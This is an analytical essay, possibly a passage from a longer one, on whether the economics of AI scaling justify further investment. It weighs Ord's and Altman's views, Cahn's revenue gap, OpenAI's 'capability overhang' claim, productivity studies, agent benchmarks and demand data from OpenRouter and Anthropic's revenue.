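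Better algorithms do not change Ord's conclusion about the power law. He used estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level. This reduces the compute needed at every point on the curve but does not change the curve's shape, so the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times more compute. The savings would still matter a great deal to a developer paying for that compute.

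The twentieth power also depends on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach if the loss on text has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from such a floor might be a more meaningful measure. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, halving that distance takes about 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it is far less than a million times and close to the 70-fold steps between OpenAI's models. Ord is right about diminishing returns, but their severity depends a lot on whether loss is measured from zero or from the floor, and neither measure is in dollars.

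In *Three Observations*, published a month after Ord's essay, Altman (2025) accepted the diminishing returns but drew the opposite conclusion, writing that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future." His first observation was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second was that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which leads people to use much more of it. The third was that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially".

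Because intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Exponential growth in value keeps up with this cost only if it is fast enough. The table starts with a model that costs 1 and is worth 3.

| Step in intelligence | Cost | Value if it grows 5× per step | Value if it grows 20× per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
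| 1 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 375 | 24,000 |

The values in both columns grow exponentially, but in the slower one the investment loses money from the second step on. If value grows super-exponentially, the multiplier keeps rising and must eventually pass ten. Altman's conclusion would then follow in the long run, provided the developer can pay for the steps before that point. He offered no measurements showing that value grows this way, and he had an obvious interest in the claim because he headed a company that was raising money to build data centres.

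His second observation also makes the third less useful to an investor. If the price of today's capability falls tenfold in a year, users may gain enormously while the developer earns less from it, unless usage grows at least tenfold. Social value can grow faster than cost even while developers lose money.

Ord accepted that what Altman described was possible. He acknowledged that revenue might grow much faster than technical quality, and that if it grew faster than spending, a few developers would each have reason to invest as much as they could. He also thought early supporters of scaling had recognized that spending could rise a long way before even a large company ran out of money. Ord and Altman disagree less about the scaling curve than about how valuable further progress along it will be, and sales are better evidence on that than any measurement of loss.

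### ChatGPT and the cloud companies

OpenAI had not wanted the distraction of a product, but ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, became one of the fastest-growing ever. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. OpenAI's revenue rose from $1.6 billion in late 2023 to $3.4 billion by June 2024, according to reporting cited in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*.

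The cloud companies responded by building more data centres. Sequoia's *Steel, Servers and Power* put the large technology companies' annualised capex at $229 billion in mid-2024, up from $138 billion a year earlier, and used the extra $91 billion as a rough measure of spending on new AI data centres. Because these took 18 to 24 months to build, the companies were mostly betting on demand in late 2025 and 2026, not meeting the demand of that summer.

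Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, argued on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was much greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity.

Pichai's argument supports building even without much confidence in AI. If running short of chips would cost a company four times as much as having too many, it should build whenever it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the demand will come. But much of the business a company fears losing would go to its rivals, so several companies can each be right to build for the same customers and still end up with too many data centres. His reasoning is good evidence that competition was driving capex, but weaker evidence that customers would pay for all of it.

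In June 2024, Goldman Sachs published the best-known doubts from a bank about AI spending. Jim Covello, its head of global equity research, asked what problem AI would solve that could justify about $1 trillion of planned spending. He thought the technology was too expensive for the work it could do, unlike the early internet, which had offered a cheaper way of doing things from the beginning.

### Cahn's missing revenue

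David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how far AI revenue fell short of the amount needed to justify spending on chips. He started with the revenue run rate of Nvidia, which sold most of the chips used for AI. He doubled it because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going to energy, buildings and generators. He doubled it again to give the companies that use the chips to sell AI a 50% gross margin. He then subtracted a generous estimate of actual AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta.

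| $ billion | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's run rate, as implied by Cahn's totals | 50 | 150 |
| Total data centre cost (×2) | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue needed for a 50% margin (×2) | 200 | 600 |
| AI revenue he allowed for | 75 | 100 |
| Gap | 125 | 500 |

The gap depends heavily on the margin. At a 20% margin, the revenue needed in June 2024 would have been $375 billion and the gap $275 billion. Margins matter to investors, but a company earning 20% still covers the cost of its chips.

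Cahn also compares revenue over two different periods. In his original article, quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn*, the required revenue is what one year's chips must earn over their whole lifetime. If they last five years, $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year. The industry would need $600 billion a year only after buying chips at the same rate for five years, when all five years' worth would be running at once. Cahn subtracted a single year's revenue from the $600 billion in 2024, when most of those chips had not been installed. His $500 billion gap is better read as the growth in annual revenue that the industry would eventually need than as money already missing.

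Cahn expected much of the cost to fall on investors. Supporters of the spending had compared it to building railways, which eventually attracted passengers. Cahn replied that a railway owner has few competitors, while anyone with enough money can rent out chips by the hour, so prices tend to fall towards running costs. Chips also lose value much faster than railways do, because newer chips keep replacing them. He still expected AI to create a great deal of value, and thought cheap compute would help the companies that build on it.

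### How the forecasts have fared

Cahn was wrong about the supply of chips, or at least early. He wrote in June 2024 that the shortage had almost ended and that Nvidia's next chip, the B100, would bring a final surge in demand. By November 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, an annual rate of more than $460 billion and three times the figure Cahn had used in his calculation. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* that demand for compute still exceeded supply. The long fall in rental prices that Cahn feared cannot begin while demand exceeds supply.

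Revenue grew slowly at first and then quickly. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* put OpenAI and Anthropic on track to earn a combined $20 billion in 2025, after their revenues had tripled annually for two years. At the end of that year, Cahn's *AI in 2026* (2025) still put AI's revenue from end users in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with trillions in investment planned over five years. Anthropic's revenue run rate of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly half of what Cahn had allowed for the entire industry two years earlier.

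*Steel, Servers and Power* predicted that the data centres started in 2024 would show between late 2025 and early 2026 whether larger models could create new sources of revenue. Anthropic's growth and its first quarterly operating profit came close to that period. These results support the decision to build the data centres, although they do not separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better training methods or more chips to serve customers.

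The gap has still widened, because spending grew too. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn takes forecasts of about $750 billion for the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and doubles them to get $1.5 trillion of required revenue. One doubling is enough because capex already includes the cost of the buildings. Cahn calls his method "consistent and predictive", and it has been consistent, but it calculates only how much revenue a given amount of spending would need. The result doesn't depend on whether customers are about to arrive, so the larger number is not a new reason to expect a crash.

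Goldman Sachs now expects the five largest spenders to put about $1.2 trillion into AI infrastructure in 2027 alone, according to The Business Times. In 2024, Covello thought a similar sum, spread over several years, would be hard to justify. But his doubt was about returns, which a spending forecast does not measure.

Pichai's forecast looks better so far, because companies that had held back in 2024 would have had less to sell during the 2026 shortage. But the chips bought in 2024 have years of use left, and most of the money has gone into newer ones, so nobody can yet say whether the boom as a whole will earn back its cost.

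## The claim that models have outrun their users, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, while cloud companies were still building for future demand, OpenAI's executives began to say that most people used only a fraction of what its models could already do. If so, many customers had little reason to pay for a better model. But OpenAI and Microsoft urged people to use AI more, and OpenAI kept planning ever larger data centres.

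### From saturated chat to a "capability overhang"

Altman made an early version of the claim in August 2025, at a dinner with reporters a week after the rocky launch of GPT-5. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reports him saying that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it. He also said that models were still improving rapidly and that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. These statements are compatible, because most of the new capacity was for inference, and API traffic from businesses and programmers had just doubled within 48 hours. But the claim about chat was also convenient for Altman, because it explained why many people saw little improvement in GPT-5 without conceding that progress had slowed.

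The claim soon widened from chat to work. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) said that the main constraint on organisations was now their own readiness, not the models or the tools. At the end of December, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of a "model overhang", writing that "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" (Chopra, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, then said something similar about people's everyday experience of AI. She expected the company that best turned research into useful products to lead the market. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* described the claim as the industry's story for 2026.

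In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, the company published its measurements of this gap in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, presented them together with an offer to help countries bring AI into schools, health care and other services.

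Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the idea had come up repeatedly at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). In February Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, described workers who give AI tasks that are too small, such as a simple search, or too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. He called closing the gap "the biggest story in AI in 2026" (Semafor, 2026, *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user*).

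People often run three claims together here:

- Most users need no better model for what they do.
- Organisations absorb new capabilities slowly.
- Nobody would pay for more capability.

Only the last would remove customer demand as a reason for scaling. Even if most people were satisfied and most firms were slow, a developer could still profit from a better model by selling it to a few customers who value it highly.

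### How OpenAI measured the overhang

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model works through it in extra text, which developers count in reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures "thinking capabilities" by the number of these tokens. Its main comparison covers only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone in it has access to the same reasoning models and tools. Ranked by reasoning tokens used, the "typical user" is the median subscriber and the "power user" is the subscriber at the 95th percentile.

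| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Power user against typical user | 7× | almost 3× |
| Average OpenAI employee against typical user | 15× | more than 5× |
| Leading countries against lagging countries | 3× | – |

Dividing 7 by 3 suggests that the power user sends a little over twice as many messages and that each message triggers almost three times as much reasoning, so heavy users also give ChatGPT harder work.

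The January paper also reports that many employees whose companies pay for ChatGPT Enterprise have never tried some of its main tools. Those figures come from OpenAI's earlier enterprise report, which also gave the shares for daily users, but the January paper omits these.

| Tool never used | Monthly users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 19% | 3% |
| Reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| Search | 12% | 1% |

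Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT daily at work has tried all three tools at least once. Tools go untried mostly because some employees seldom open ChatGPT.

OpenAI's evidence that deeper use brings greater benefits comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. On average, they said ChatGPT saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's unit for charging for advanced features, as those who reported saving no time. But the workers estimated their own savings. Also, a programmer whose work suits AI will probably both use it more and save more time, so a colleague with a different job would not necessarily save as much time by using as many credits.

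### What a sevenfold gap can show

OpenAI defines the overhang as a gap between models and people, but its main figure compares power users with other users. Power users would still be seven times ahead if every subscriber doubled their use, or if a new model could do twice as much and nobody changed their habits. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the limit of what the tools can do. OpenAI also says the overhang is growing, but gives the sevenfold figure for only one date.

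Most products have a few very heavy users, and we can't tell why other people use a product less from the ratio alone. If a library's keenest readers borrow seven times as many books as its median member, some of the others may not know what is on the shelves, or they may already read as much as they want to.

It also depends on how "typical" is defined. Friar said that frontier users consume seven times as much as the "average user", whereas the paper compares them with the median. A few very heavy users raise the average but not the median. If use follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, a person who uses seven times the median uses only about 3.5 times the average.

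Reasoning tokens also measure effort rather than results, since a clear question may get a good answer with fewer tokens than a muddled one. *AI for self empowerment* equates seven times the thinking with seven times the compute. By this measure, a country or company closes its overhang by using more reasoning tokens, which OpenAI sells.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* made this conflict of interest central to its criticism, and added that the 19% who had never used data analysis might have no data to analyse. The enterprise report partly answers that objection. Even among people who work in data analysis, those at the 95th percentile used the tool 16 times as much as the median. These workers do have data, although some may prefer other software for analysing it. For everyone else the objection stands, because OpenAI has not shown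 how many of the people who ignore a tool would benefit from it.

heise online also pointed out that OpenAI cannot see how much a country uses other companies' models, and that its figures do not show that more use makes a country more productive. The country rankings have another weakness, which OpenAI itself acknowledges. In poorer countries $20 a month is a larger share of income, so the people who pay it may be unusually keen users. That may help explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam come out highest on average use of advanced reasoning.

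OpenAI's usage data suggest that it could sell more, but they could make it harder to justify raising money for stronger models. A Plus subscriber who became a power user would also need seven times as much compute while still paying $20. OpenAI gains from heavier use mainly when people move to more expensive plans or businesses pay by the token.

### Satisfied users or an unfinished product

The technology analyst Benedict Evans gave a less flattering explanation in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026). He thinks talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that a product meets a need well enough for many people to keep using it. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only about 5% paid. OpenAI's year-end figures showed that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Some of them presumably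 joined partway through the year, so the daily figure understates their use after joining, but it is still low for a product that OpenAI wants people to rely on throughout the day.

OpenAI and Evans agree that people make little use of the models, but they disagree about what has to change. Chatterji attributed the problem to how workers use AI. Evans thinks that people may not know what to ask when they face an empty chat box, or that a chatbot may be the wrong product for the task. Simo's emphasis on useful products is closer to Evans's view than to Chatterji's. Evans also doubts that a stronger model would help people who cannot think of a use for the current one. OpenAI, however, hopes that advertising will let it give free users its best models and so get them to use ChatGPT more.

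Usage data suggest that most people want fairly ordinary help from ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small share. The study is not fully independent of OpenAI, since it uses the company's data and its first author is the company's chief economist.

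These results fit Altman's remark about chat. A model that already writes a good workout plan or a polite email has little room to improve at those tasks, although better answers could still matter to someone asking about a medical problem. The results do not show that most users are satisfied, because Chatterji and colleagues classified what people asked for and did not measure how much better the answers could have been. People may also avoid asking for things they have learned a model does badly.

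Message counts are also a poor measure of demand for compute. Suppose that 96 out of 100 requests are everyday questions that use 500 tokens each, and the other four are programming jobs that use 100,000 each. The programming jobs are 4% of the requests but use 89% of the tokens. A developer could have no room left to improve everyday chat and still need many more chips for its other customers.

### More code but few more releases

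Software is the best place to test whether organisations absorb AI slowly, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of AI tool use to compare how developers' output changed around the time they started using the tools with how it changed among similar developers.

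Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But finished releases rose by only about 30%.

Quartz reported that developers using the interactive tools wrote 741% more lines of code, submitted 65% more work for review and finished 20% more releases. People have to check, combine or approve the code at each later stage, and writing it faster does not give them more time to do so.

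Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below one means that each is of limited use without more of the other. A standard production function with this elasticity shows how strict the limit can be. If AI effort A and human effort H carry equal weight, output is

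Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When AI effort (A) and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, but if H stays fixed, no further increase in A can raise it above 1.26. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the formula shows how a much better coding model could produce little extra software if people still had to do everything else.

The limit would loosen if a stronger model could both write and review code, because some of the work in H would move into A. Slow absorption is therefore not always a reason to stop improving models, since some improvements speed it up.

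Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. These marketplaces exclude software that companies write for themselves, so the finding is weaker evidence about business customers than about the public.

### How one company doubled its output

A more detailed study followed a software company that tried hard to close the gap. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for approval, and merging it adds them to the shared code. The company did not limit how many tokens its developers could use.

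*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control for other changes at the company. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, then kept rising with experience. The company as a whole came close to its target only in the tenth month.

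Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so the gain does not seem to come mainly from longer hours or from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely visible in old code. That difference matters for large companies, which often depend on decades-old software.

Most of the extra work fell on code review, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, or in fixes after merging. The company may have removed a bottleneck with little harm to code quality, or it may have let through problems that take longer to appear.

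This is good evidence that absorbing AI takes time even under favourable conditions, but it does not establish that an overhang was there from the start. Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, during the same months, and the share of pull requests that the company studied labelled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. Developers were learning to use AI while the AI was improving, and He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the different models. If most of the gain came from learning, the company could have gained nearly as much with the models of mid-2025, but if most of it came from the newer models, the older ones had been holding the gain back. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain because developers were not assigned to the tools at random.

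### Does diffusion set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion (the spread of a technology through an economy), not capability, sets the pace of AI's economic effects. A new capability has little economic effect until someone builds a useful product around it, people learn to use that product and organisations change how they work. Each step can take longer than training the next model.

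Computers offer a precedent. He and colleagues cite research showing that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, taught people new skills and moved decisions further down the hierarchy.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar case in a talk in June 2026. In Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* (2026), he gives the example of particle physics, where a model can already suggest experiments but people still need costly equipment and expert labour to run them. He also lists old computer systems, governance and trust among the problems that he says "don't go away just as a function of scaling up an AI model". Scott has a commercial interest in this argument because Microsoft sells help with these problems, but Demirer and colleagues'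 results support it for software.

Yet he also said that much of what he was building with coding agents had not been possible the previous November, so capability had limited that work until about six months before he spoke. A sufficiently capable agent may also require less reorganisation if it can use a company's existing software and follow its procedures as a new employee would. The diffusion argument is strongest where the remaining steps involve physical work, legal responsibility or agreement between people, because a better model does not directly remove those steps.

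Slow diffusion also changes what a developer earns from having the leading model. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to approach its target, while GPT-5 arguably led for less than three. A customer may therefore learn to use AI with one model and do most of its profitable work with a later one, perhaps from a rival, so that the first model's developer gets only part of the reward. That developer still needs a competitive model when the customer is ready to buy more, so slow diffusion can keep it racing even when the latest improvement has little immediate use.

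### Whether anyone would pay for more

None of these findings shows that customers would refuse to pay for a stronger model. Evans's 5% and Chatterji and colleagues' conversations describe consumers, and businesses that pay by the token behave quite differently. OpenAI said in its enterprise report that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API had risen about 320-fold in a year, and that nearly 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens of all kinds. Use started from a low level because reasoning models were new, but these organisations still adopted a recent capability quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all businesses are slow to absorb AI.

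An organisation can buy more tokens without wanting a better model, as Murphy's argument about the existing market showed. If it has found one reliable use for AI, it might buy 320 times as many tokens for that same use. The January paper does not examine what anyone would pay for more capability, so it cannot establish whether growth in token use reflects demand for better models. Sales of the strongest models at higher prices are a better test of that demand.

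Typical users may also account for little of the developer's revenue. Suppose that 950 subscribers pay $240 a year each and 50 businesses pay $50,000 each. The subscribers are 95% of the customers but bring in about 8% of the revenue. They could all be content with today's model, and the developer would still train a better one if the 50 businesses were willing to pay for it.

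## The case that further capability gains are needed, 2025 to 2026

A business may pay a great deal for a better model if the current one keeps failing at the business's most important work. People who think capability still limits the use of AI usually point to long tasks, where a model can do nearly every step well and still produce a result the customer can't use. On this view, a stronger model makes it worthwhile to delegate new kinds of work, which is far more valuable than improving answers that were already good enough.

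### How small errors ruin long tasks

Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long task likely to fail, as in the earlier example of a 100-step programming job. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 20-step task, a model with 95% accuracy per step succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20), and one with 99% accuracy succeeds 82% of the time.

How much a business saves depends heavily on that difference. Suppose an employee can do the task for $100. An attempt by the model costs $5, checking the result takes $30 of the employee's time, and if the result is wrong, the employee does the whole task. The average cost is then $35 plus $100 times the failure rate.

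| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Average cost | Saving against $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | $123 | −$23 |
| 95% | 36% | $99 | $1 |
| 99% | 82% | $53 | $47 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $37 | $63 |

At 95%, the business saves $1 and has little reason to use the model. At 99%, it saves $47. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only $16 more, so the model is already close to good enough for this task at 99%. On a 200-step task, however, the same improvement raises the success rate from 13% to 82%. A model can therefore have little room left to improve on short tasks while still failing most long ones, so the reliability argument is compatible with much of what OpenAI says about the capability overhang.

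The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, either 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. If the risk of a mistake that ruins the task were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be a little under a third of the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. A wider gap between the horizons would suggest that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so that the model fails some short ones and completes some long ones. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use to a customer who cannot tolerate failure.

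### Where agents fail

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim, which requires the agent to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. It scored 83.5% on an older test of short tasks.

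The agents handled clicking, typing and coding well. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. Yuan and colleagues found that agents used less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors.

These results fit the 20-step arithmetic only loosely. Each task has about 27 scoring checkpoints. If an agent passed or failed each one independently, it would need to pass about 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 earned far less credit than that. Its failures were concentrated in some tasks, while it completed others. Making every step slightly more accurate may therefore help less than fixing whatever causes whole tasks to fail.

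Scores have risen quickly since then. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a results page from a company that worked on the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its highest effort setting, completing 44.3% of tasks in one entry and 31.4% in the other, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which collects published scores, warns that the tasks and grading changed between versions of the test. Even the lower score is about 50% higher than that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 72.6%, but that includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of tasks Astra completed.

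Agents started lower on freelance work but have improved faster. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that the best agent could do only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and had an average price of $633. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's larger model, Fable 5.

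Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it used the full amount every time, one acceptable result would cost about $950 in model use, 50% more than the average project, not counting the time people spend rejecting failures. At a 50% success rate, an acceptable result would cost $300. This is the kind of change expected under the reliability argument, in which a better model makes it clearly worthwhile to automate work that wasn't worth automating before.

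The index also gives a reason to doubt part of that argument. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, so time horizons describe this work badly. Models could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. The failures look more like missing skills than small errors piling up. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that benchmark tasks of this type are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job from end to end.

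### Two research papers that failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work with no fixed list of steps. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

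The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also sought comments from AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the research design.

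Both agents stopped with more than half their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved the papers. A more accurate agent with the same judgement might have carried out a poor plan without mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The low scores and the agreement between reviewers make it unlikely that bias explains the rejections, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often agents would fail at other kinds of research. Much of the work at an AI developer is improving a measurable score, which agents already do well.

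Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that slow diffusion limits AI's economic effects, both worked on this study. Slow diffusion cannot explain its results, because the research wasn't good enough even though the agents had willing users, good equipment and plenty of time.

### Which buyers use the strongest models

Test failures show that models have room to improve, but not that anyone would pay for the improvement. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined what buyers chose. Its main data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single API and processed more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The paper also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, and programming made up almost half of recent use, so the results may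 not hold for business as a whole. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

Buyers moved to new models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at about half of all tokens early in the year before Google overtook it, and xAI took customers from both in late August. Programmers switched to each new version of Claude almost as soon as it came out, until xAI released a fast, cheap coding model.

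The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so buyers could have saved a lot of money by staying at that level of quality. Instead, they kept choosing better models, and the average price paid per token was roughly stable during 2025. This is the study's best evidence that buyers value capability.

Customers' upgrades to better models don't show how much more they would pay for them, because new models often cost the same as the ones they replaced. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A customer who upgrades at no extra charge prefers the better model, but might have refused to pay 20% more for it.

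Most use also stayed well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index that combines several capability tests. The best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. Average scores for the models used in four kinds of work were:

| Use | Average model score |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
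| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

Programmers chose stronger models than translators did, which fits the reliability argument, since code involves long chains of steps that have to work together. But prices did not closely track the seriousness of the work. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.16 for legal work.

Token counts understate how much the strongest models matter to their developers, because those models cost more per token. If a tenth of all tokens came from models that cost ten times as much per token as the rest, they would bring in just over half of the revenue.

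### New demand and switching

When a developer releases a better model, customers may find new uses for AI or switch from another model. Either can increase the developer's sales, but only new uses increase total demand.

The OpenRouter data show more switching between models than new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rivals' models hardly changed. Most major releases produced no visible jump in total use. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market, but it was not a frontier model, and its selling points were speed and low cost.

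That is some evidence against the claim that stronger models open new uses, but the comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of each release, too short a period to include businesses that need months to build a product around a new capability. Total use of OpenRouter also grew rapidly all year, which could hide the effect of any single model.

The study's estimate of price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price, should be read with the same care. Demirer and colleagues compared sellers offering the same open model on the same day and found an elasticity of −1.11, which means that a seller that cuts its price by 10% can expect to sell about 12% more tokens and earn about 1% more revenue. But many of the extra tokens would otherwise have come from another seller of the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers.

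Total demand must respond less than this. If its elasticity were −0.5, a 10% price cut across the whole market would raise use by about 5% and reduce total spending by about 5%. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices increase total spending on AI in the short run. They leave open whether lower prices increase it over several years, as firms find more uses. The estimate comes from comparing sellers of identical models, so it cannot show what customers would pay for a more capable one.

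### Anthropic's growth and slowdown

Anthropic's revenue is a broader test, since it includes sales to large companies that do not buy through OpenRouter. The Hindustan Times puts it at $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when the company launched its programming tool Claude Code. Zvi Mowshowitz puts it at $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The figures for the two quarters in between are approximate because they are inferred from Anthropic's totals. The model dates come from Anthropic's system cards (its reports on testing) for Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.

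| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Growth on previous quarter | Selected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) |
| Q4 2025 | about 1.9 | – | Opus 4.5 (November) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | about 150% | Opus 4.6 (February) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | about 150% | Opus 4.8 (May) |
| Q3 2026 | 16.8 | 45% | Opus 5 (July) |

The fastest growth followed the release of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out while the software company studied by He and colleagues was doubling its output. That timing supports the idea that better models brought in new work. But Anthropic was also improving Claude Code and adding chips, so the release dates alone don't show how much of the growth came from the models.

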